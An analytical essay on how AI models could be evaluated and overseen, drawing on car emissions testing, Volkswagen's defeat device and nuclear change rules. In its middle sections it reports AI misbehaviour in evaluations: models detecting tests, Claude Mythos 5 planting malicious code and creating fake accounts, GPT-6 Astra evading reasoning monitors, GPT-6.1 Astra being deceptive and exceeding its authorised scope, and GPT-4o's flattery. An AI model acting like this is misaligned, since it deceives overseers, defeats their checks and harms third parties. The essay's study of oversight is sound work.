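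Lawyers disagree about how much the errors matter. Charles Watkins, interviewed for *Many Groups Granted Tax-Exempt Status Don't Qualify* (Stokeld, 2020), blamed the form and the training of IRS staff. In the same article, Alexander Reid thought most people could not set up a non-profit correctly without a lawyer, and feared that the IRS would later punish harmless groups for a technical defect.

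The IRS is right that a charity with a badly worded purpose clause may do excellent work. None of the Advocate's four studies examined what the charities did, so the studies can't show how many were abusing their status. But if operations matter most, as the IRS argues, the short form's 255 characters about them are a very weak basis for approval. About a third of the organisations approved in 2014 later lost their status because they stopped filing, which is a separate problem from being unqualified at the start.

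AI rules that rely on documents have a similar weakness. A developer's frontier framework, like a charity's articles of incorporation, describes what the organization intends to do, and a regulator could find every required heading in it without learning how the model behaves. But AI regulators have an advantage over the IRS, which usually has to judge a charity before it has done much. The model already exists when its developer applies, so someone can test it.

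### Tuning cars to the laboratory

Regulators have tested cars this way for decades. In Europe, a manufacturer presents a representative vehicle of a model, and a national authority, or a technical service working for it, runs or witnesses the tests. The resulting type approval covers every car built to the same specification. American regulators also certify cars before sale, but the manufacturer runs most tests and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some.

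Until 2017, the European laboratory test for car emissions was the New European Driving Cycle. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of about 34 km/h. Acceleration was gentle, with the car taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. Buyers could compare models because every car drove the same pattern, but engineers could also design for the test because the pattern never changed.

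Manufacturers could lower a car's official carbon dioxide figure in many ways without breaking the rules. Before the roller test, the manufacturer measured how quickly the car slowed when coasting, so that the rollers could reproduce the resistance it met on the track. For this measurement, it could choose tyres with low rolling resistance and a smooth, favourable track. It could start the laboratory test with a full battery, so that the engine did less work to recharge it. It could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one it had measured. Each step lowered the figure by a few per cent, and the reductions added up.

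The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official figures for cars' carbon dioxide emissions with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. The records give a good estimate of actual emissions because burning a litre of fuel always produces about the same amount of carbon dioxide. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge et al., 2016) used data on about a million cars and found that actual emissions were 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 42% above it for cars sold in 2015.

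The growth of the gap is more revealing than its size. Drivers use air conditioning, climb hills and go faster than cars did in the test, so some gap was inevitable. But drivers did not change nearly enough in 14 years to explain a rise from 9% to 42%. Most of the increase must have come from the cars and from how manufacturers tested them. Some of it involved no cheating, since stop-start systems save more fuel in a test with a lot of idling than on a motorway.

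The effect on climate policy was large. Official emissions of the average new car in the EU fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, a drop of roughly 30%. Adding 9% to the first figure and 42% to the second to estimate emissions in real driving gives about 185 and 170, a drop of about 8%, so the official drop was nearly four times as large as the real one.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

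Tuning of this kind makes a car look better than it is, but the car still behaves roughly the same in the laboratory as on the road. Volkswagen made its diesel cars control nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that damage the lungs, very differently in the two settings. Fully controlling these pollutants in a diesel engine uses extra fuel or a urea solution that the driver has to refill, so Volkswagen's engineers had reasons to do it only when a regulator was measuring.

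Their software detected the test from inputs that included the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's notice of violation (September 2015). During a test, the car runs on rollers through a known pattern of speeds while nobody turns the wheel. When the inputs matched a test, the engine computer ran the emission controls properly, and otherwise it reduced them. Contag and colleagues later analysed the code in *How They Did It* (2017) and found that it compared the distance the car had covered at each moment with stored curves for the official test cycles. They found potential test-detecting code in more than 400 of about 900 versions of the engine software, spanning eight years.

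US rules also required Volkswagen to describe in its application any software that made the emission controls less effective, but it left this software out. The approval was therefore based on a measurement Volkswagen had rigged and a self-report it had falsified, and the two agreed with each other.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem while measuring diesel cars' emissions on American roads for the ICCT, which expected that strict US limits had made the cars cleaner than European ones. They fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove them through cities, on motorways and into the mountains. The Passat also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Thompson and colleagues reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). On the road, the Jetta emitted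 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit.

The researchers had also tested both Volkswagens on rollers at a California state laboratory, where they met the limit. That ruled out wear and faulty parts, which would have made the cars fail in the laboratory too. The BMW showed that a diesel could mostly meet the limit on the same roads. It was still possible that the test was weak and an honest engineer had designed controls that passed it but coped badly with real driving. Volkswagen gave regulators explanations of that sort for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that achieved little.

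The EPA and California told Volkswagen they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. About 482,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide contained the software. An outsider's measurements had exposed the discrepancy, but regulators could not learn the cause until they threatened to withhold the next approval.

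### Choosing which AI model to submit

AI developers can game a test by choosing what they enter in it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which developers quote in their announcements. When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on the site. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", as its announcement noted, and customers could not download it. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. When they added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

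Meta's announcement mentioned that the ranked version differed from the released one, so Meta had not cheated in the way Volkswagen had. But a reader who saw only the ranking would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the product. Regulators would have the same problem if a developer sent them a version with stronger refusals than the one it meant to sell. Recording exactly which snapshot the examiner tested and comparing it with the released one would solve most of this problem.

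It would not stop developers from selecting lucky results. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one will score about 20 points above its true level on average. On the site's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, a modest advantage that can still move a model several places in a crowded ranking. A developer with one entry gets no such bonus. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, and trying several versions is also a normal way to find a better one. An examiner can remove the bonus by retesting the chosen version with fresh questions.

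The bonus could matter more for safety tests, because a developer may need to pass only once. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of 27 such models will pass, assuming the results are independent. An approval rule would therefore need to limit the number of attempts and require applicants to disclose their failures.

### Models that suspect a test

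Unlike a car, which needs an engineer to write code that detects a test, an AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because it learns from huge amounts of text and can reason about its situation. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* reported that testers in 2025 found Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarking that a scenario looked like a test, and that Anthropic conceded it needed to make its scenarios "more realistic".

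By 2026 the issue affected how evaluators interpreted a serious incident. In July, during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also misbehaved in the tests.

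The institute then replayed the situation in simulations and read the models' reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

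This makes it hard to excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the situation wasn't real. A model that accepts poor arguments for that belief in a test could also accept them in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better in the same kind of test, but the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Suppose a model attacks in 2% of the runs it classes as likely tests and in 20% of the others. If it classes 90% of the examiner's runs as likely tests, the examiner will see attacks in 3.8% of them. If it classes only 10% of comparable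 situations in its real work that way, it will attack in 18.2% of them. An examiner who saw the rate fall from 18% to 4% between two models could not tell from the rate alone whether the second was safer or only classed more runs as likely tests.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what influences it. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows an ability but gives little indication of how often a model would use it unprompted. Still, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, an examiner can't take that as proof that the model didn't suspect a test.

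Evaluators are also trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company and compared the simulation's records with those of real coding sessions at the institute. Souly (2026) reports in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that none of the models tested could reliably tell the two apart. The study still lists test awareness and the range of situations covered as limitations, and AISI warned readers to interpret the results cautiously, even with 297 scenarios.

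West Virginia University used a simpler solution and measured cars in ordinary use, where there was no test for their software to recognise. An examiner can do something similar with records of an AI model's real work, although these contain private data and show only the situations that came up. Any long drive would have exposed the Volkswagens, but a rare and catastrophic action by a model may not appear in the records until the harm has been done.

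### Tests without the users' tools

Test conditions can differ from ordinary use even when nobody is gaming the test. Official figures for plug-in hybrid cars depend on an assumption about how often people charge them. The European Commission (2024) examined fuel data from cars registered in 2021 and found that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official carbon dioxide figures, largely because drivers charged them less than the formula assumed. Ordinary petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures under the newer laboratory test.

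An AI model's performance also depends on the set-up around it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo real software bugs to fix. It fixed 1.3% of them when it received relevant files and had to answer in one go. The same model fixed 12.5% when it could search the code, edit it and run tests through an interface designed for it. An examiner who used only the first set-up would have underestimated the model's ability nearly tenfold.

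*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compared several such additions, including tools and better prompting. It estimated that most of them improved performance on relevant tasks more than a fivefold increase in training computing power would have. This complicates laws that use the number of training operations to decide which models to cover. It also complicates a one-time examination, because users can build new tools afterward without the developer changing the model.

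Missing safeguards cause the opposite error. Anthropic, assessing other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, noted that the tested set-up lacked protections that come with its commercial products, such as filters for hacking requests. Dunton (2026) pointed out in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the versions in AISI's July test were not on sale in that form either. A regulator would want tests with safeguards, to learn more about what customers will experience, and tests without them, to learn more about the model's own tendencies. The tests without safeguards matter because a thief who copies the model's weights gets it without the filters.

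### A test that stopped a release

Although there are many ways to pass undeservedly, testing before release did stop a model in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its actions.

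This is good evidence that alignment tests can reveal a problem, even in a model that might suspect it is being tested, and that a company will sometimes act on the result. The decision also hurt OpenAI. It came a day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. By then it seemed to be worrying investors, which is hard to explain if it was a publicity stunt, as some people suspected.

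But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them, set the pass mark and decided what to do about the result. OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment thresholds after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it might have set a lower pass mark two months earlier. Raising a threshold after a bad experience is sensible, but a company that sets its own threshold can also lower it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that no private company should make this decision, because each has strong financial reasons to release its systems and its rivals may be less careful.

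Test results for GPT-6 Astra, which is already on the market, depended greatly on the choice of test. OpenAI's system card reports that, overall, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in alignment evaluations. On the day OpenAI shelved the model's successor, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true because OpenAI averaged over many situations, while AISI focused on a particularly dangerous one. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk found its reasoning uncertain and noted that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real" (quoted in Jackson).

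OpenAI does not rely on the release test alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, monitoring them inside the company and blocking misuse after release. OpenAI also has to test again, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Further training might remove the deception, or it might only teach the model to pass the two evaluations it had failed. If OpenAI used the same evaluations to guide the training and to judge the result, a pass would not show which had happened. An outside examiner with scenarios OpenAI had never seen would have a better chance of finding out.

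## How an AI system changes after release, and what outsiders can see

Even an excellent test covers only the version the examiner used. After release, a developer can change an AI system in many ways without renaming it, and most of those ways don't involve retraining the model.

### The layers under one product name

A user's question passes through more than the model. The company usually adds its own instructions, called the system prompt. It may also screen the question and the answer with separate safety classifiers, choose which of several models responds, and fetch documents for that model to read. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to this surrounding system, and notes that current rules mostly concern the model. The table covers the main layers.

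| Layer | What a change can alter | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost anything, including knowledge, tone and refusals | A new style or new mistakes, but not their cause |
| System prompt | Tone, opinions, topics and rules to follow | Often an abrupt change of manner or subject |
| Safety classifiers | Which requests and answers the system blocks | New refusals; a loosened filter only when asking for something forbidden |
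| Routing | Which model or server responds | Uneven quality from one question to the next |
| Retrieval | Which documents or web pages the model reads first | Different sources, if the product shows them |
| Tools | What the model can do, such as running code or sending email | New features, but not always wider permissions behind an old one |
| Computing budget per answer | How long the model reasons about a problem | Faster answers, or worse ones to hard questions |
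| Numerical precision | Accuracy, usually slightly, in return for lower running costs | Usually nothing |

Some of these changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and that they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. Users had little reason to suspect the servers, since models also give bad answers when the infrastructure is working properly.

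Retrieval can change a system's behaviour even if the company does nothing. In July 2025, people asked xAI's Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral joke in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When people asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI dealt with both problems by editing the prompts (Willison, 2025). The charity system has no close equivalent, because new online posts don't change a charity's programme.

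The same model can also behave differently depending on who sells it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service for developers lacks. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, stated the reduced numerical precision at which it ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Groq ran the same weights without stating its precision. Abraham and Bucknall also found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon listed it as available for another 143 days. A regulator that withdrew approval from a model would have to find every company still serving it.

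### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. To make such an update, OpenAI rates the model's answers and adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. For this update, it added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main rating signal, which had been limiting flattery.

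Before release, automated tests of the update's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. None of the release tests tracked flattery, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. The only warning came from some of the in-house experts who chat with each new model before launch, who thought this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later said was the wrong call.

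On Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, users had received the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. A legal duty to report significant changes might not have helped, because OpenAI didn't think the change was significant, and an honest report would have consisted mostly of good test results.

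Flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, so user feedback helped reveal the problem within days. But if the update had instead made the model slightly more willing to help with a cyberattack, very few users would have asked the kind of question that revealed it.

### Grok's instructions change twice

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, or instructions, of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement. For a few hours, the change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about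 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit in May had got around it. In the statement, which IT-Online also carried, the company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and to have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish the system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It did not explain how the person had managed to make the edit or why nobody noticed at first, heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out.

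Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a published instruction over the 4 July weekend that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed a different change, an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to software that fed into the bot. That update unexpectedly added old instructions to the prompt. The company switched the bot off 16 hours after the update.

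Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI removed instructions one at a time, ran other experiments, and identified three instructions it held responsible for the behavior. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. xAI said it tests changes to the bot before releasing them, and tests each new model first alone and then connected to the bot with its system prompt. The underlying model had not changed in July, and xAI did not say why its other tests had missed the old instructions.

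Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested that the company publish them automatically whenever it put new ones into use. In September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed that it had last updated its prompt collection on 18 November 2025. It seems unlikely that no prompt had changed in those ten months, but outsiders can't check.

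OpenAI knew it had changed its model but misjudged the effect. In July, xAI initially didn't know what it had changed. Even an honest company can't report an instruction that nobody there realises is active, but a record generated automatically from the running system could have included it.

Few of xAI's competitors offer even an incomplete record. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for Google DeepMind's or Meta's most advanced systems. By April 2026, Anthropic was the only major developer that published the prompts for its chat products, according to Willison (2026).

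### What developers disclose about their updates

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it changes how a deployed system behaves without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. To see how much outsiders can learn, they scored nine companies that offer access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics including version names, public change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations.

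One author answered the questions from public documents, terms of service and ordinary customer access, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, both authors searched for counterexamples, including in archived pages.

The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the total, which combines things as different as whether software can read the change log and whether a safety report names the model it describes.

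| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Give models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Document a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
| Permit outside benchmarking in their terms | 3 |
| Publish which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they evaluated | 1 |
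| Let an outsider match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but a customer can't tell whether the results describe the model that is answering. Over nineteen months, DeepSeek provided ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which of the dated snapshots offered to developers, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Chatbot users have even less information, because none of the seven companies that run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot it was using.

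Anthropic was the only company to identify the version it tested, and it did so only in part. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released version, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is cautious for a safety test, though those figures don't describe the product. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the model served under that name has the same weights, prompt and filters as the one in the card.

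Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, already offers a technical solution. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files, which changes if anyone alters them. An evaluator who notes the code during a test can later request the same version and compare. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the code, and the hash doesn't cover a filter or prompt that someone adds outside those files. Still, Replicate's example shows that whether evaluators can link a test to a specific version depends mostly on what companies choose to offer.

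The finding that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking calls for more caution, because only Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that a company could plausibly apply such a clause to an evaluator. They cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI, which reportedly involved benchmarking. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Cohere had the highest score relative to the points available to it despite prohibiting benchmarking, which suggests that a company with good documentation isn't necessarily open to outside checks.

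The study has other limits. It had only one rater, so we don't know how closely a second person's scores would have agreed. Meta restricted access to its service for part of the study, so some of Meta's scores are based only on documents. And because the study used only public evidence, a zero doesn't show that a company keeps no internal record. The EU's AI Office can demand documents that customers never see, so it may be able to make the match that outsiders can't.

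### Detecting a changed model from its answers

Outsiders who can't inspect a model can still check for changes by comparing its answers over time. A single different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed, because language models choose partly at random among likely next words, so their answers to the same question vary. Testers have to compare many answers to see whether the overall pattern has shifted.

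Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting matches. They send the same prompts to a reference model and to the service they are checking. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Then they calculate

D = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the new answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two groups)

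Suppose two reference answers match in 20 places on average, and so do two new answers. If the models are identical, a reference answer and a new one should also match in about 20 places, and D should be close to zero. If they match in only 14, D is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 12 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

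The method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as reduced precision and hidden watermarks, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. It did much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit precision. It could also detect that a model had received a little extra training on code, even when the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so an update to a model's coding skills may also change its other behavior.

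In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the method to check 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. This was possible because anyone can download Llama. For a closed model, outsiders can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change, but not whether the developer ever served the model it evaluated. A government examiner could fill this gap by saving a few hundred answers during the pre-deployment evaluation and later comparing them with the public product's answers. An examiner with a trusted copy of the model could make a finer comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes checks in which both copies use the same random numbers, so the examiner can compare individual tokens instead of overall patterns.

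Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Some services reveal the probabilities a model assigns to its most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send such a service the single letter "x" several times and average the probabilities it returns. This can detect a single step of extra training, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's method. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

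A 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a way to detect changes in a model from its answers. The method uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. With randomness set to the minimum, even a tiny change in the weights can make one of those words disappear from the answers. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public change log confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the services were cheap, so the leading developers may change their models more or less often.

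A company could evade such tests by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, leaving most answers unchanged. The tests can also raise false alarms when honest companies use undocumented settings that alter answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two cases by looking for individual answers that would be very strange from the advertised model, since a changed setting tends to shift all the answers a little. It reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries.

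None of these tests shows whether a change matters. A harmless server upgrade might trigger an alarm, while a model that had become dangerous only in response to rare requests might not. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the statistical distance between two versions and the difference in how well they wrote code. Publishing every alarm would not help users much. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that people need to hear about changes that affect how far they should rely on a system, and that telling them about every update would overload them. Regulators can best use an alarm as a reason to ask the developer what happened and to repeat the safety tests.

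### How quickly an approval becomes outdated

Suppose an examiner approves a model partly because it refuses to help with biological weapons. Each later update independently has a 2% chance of breaking this property, and nobody tests it again. The chance that the property still holds after n updates is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% after five updates, 82% after ten and 55% after 30. From the 35th update onwards, the property is more likely to have failed than to have survived.

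The 2% is an illustration, but 30 updates is not extreme. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A developer that did the same and also revised its system prompt every two weeks would make 31 changes a year, not counting changes to filters, routing and tools.

An approval usually covers more than one property. If it covered ten, and each update had an independent 2% chance of breaking each one, the chance that all ten would still hold after 30 updates would be about 0.2%. Retesting lowers the risk considerably. If the developer tests the refusals before releasing each update, and catches and repairs four out of five failures, the risk per update falls to 0.4%, and the chance that this one property still holds after 30 updates is 89%.

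Real updates are not independent. If careless developers cause most failures, the average approval lasts longer than the formula implies, although a regulator may not know which developers are careless. The formula also leaves out repairs, such as OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o, and counts each update as a single risk. OpenAI thought its April update failed because it combined changes that had each looked good.

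### If models learn while people use them

The calculation assumes that updates are separate, countable events. This is generally true of today's models, because the developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then releases it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name does so by looking up stored text, and its weights stay the same until the next update.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed during use. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. CodeBot refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users, often security professionals with legitimate reasons, object to its refusals. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies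 users, it may gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it or deciding to change it. It could also learn about hacking from the security researchers it works with.

Such changes would be hard to undo. A developer can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the model's weights. The same weights also hold the model's safety training, which further learning could weaken because neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. Continual testing might not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Copies of the model at different companies could also become less alike as they learned from different users, so testing one copy would reveal less and less about the others.

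In January 2026, the Oxford post stated that learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models and seemed fairly far off. Companies have strong reasons to want it, because an assistant that cannot learn from use repeats mistakes its users have corrected many times.

A rule that requires a report after each significant change would work badly for a learning model, because every step might be too small to report. The charity system partly avoids this problem by requiring a return every year, even if the charity thinks it has nothing to report. A yearly report on a learning model could compare its current behaviour with its behaviour at approval, if the developer had kept the original snapshot and tests.

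## Who decides that a change must be reported

A model that learns in use might change thousands of times without any single change seeming worth a report, but somebody has to judge whether each one is minor. In most regimes, the regulator writes the criteria and the company making the change applies them. Outsiders rarely see the changes that the company classes as minor. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft have worked this way for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the failures.

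### How a nuclear operator clears its own changes

A US nuclear plant's licence is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, lists the accidents it must withstand and includes calculations of what would happen in each. Since 1962, a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, has let operators change much of what the report describes without getting approval first.

The current text of eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* requires an operator to get a licence amendment for a change that would alter the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or meet any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover a change that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to fail, or how much harm either would do. The other four cover a change that could cause a new type of accident, could cause a failure with a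 new result, would exceed or alter a limit on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or departs from the established methods of calculation.

Suppose an operator wants to install a different kind of pump. Its engineers check whether the pump affects anything the safety report relies on. If it does, they assess it against the eight criteria and write down their reasons. If the pump meets none of them, the operator installs it. The operator must keep the written evaluation until the licence ends and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary in a report due at least every 24 months. The NRC may first read about the pump two years after it started running, although inspectors also sample these evaluations.

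The criteria used to be stricter on paper. An operator needed approval whenever the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", however slightly. In 1995, the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1 had carried out refuelling outages in a way that its safety analysis did not cover, and it then reviewed the rule (NRC, 1997). The revised rule, NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), allowed minimal increases. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people had confused whether a change was safe with whether the NRC had to review it. A change can turn out to be badly designed even when the operator correctly concluded that it didn't need approval.

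### The steam generators at San Onofre

This happened at the San Onofre plant in California. In a steam generator, thin tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor, which boils clean water outside the tubes to make steam for a turbine. In 2004, Southern California Edison ordered four replacement generators from Mitsubishi. According to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear*, the new tubes used an alloy that resisted corrosion better but conducted about 10% less heat. To compensate, Mitsubishi gave the tubes 11% more surface area, but had to fit them into the same space. Edison's specification also stated that Edison intended to justify the design under 50.59, which further constrained the engineers.

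Edison evaluated the replacement and concluded that only some technical specifications needed amending, such as the rules for inspecting and repairing tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation in 2009 and raised no issues. Edison installed the new generators at one reactor in 2010 and at the other by early 2011.

On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, one of the steam generators began to leak. It reached about 82 gallons a day, below the licence's limit of 150 for a single generator, and the estimated dose to a member of the public was one two-millionth of the yearly limit. The underlying damage was more serious, as more than 100 tubes had worn against each other and eight failed pressure tests. Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013.

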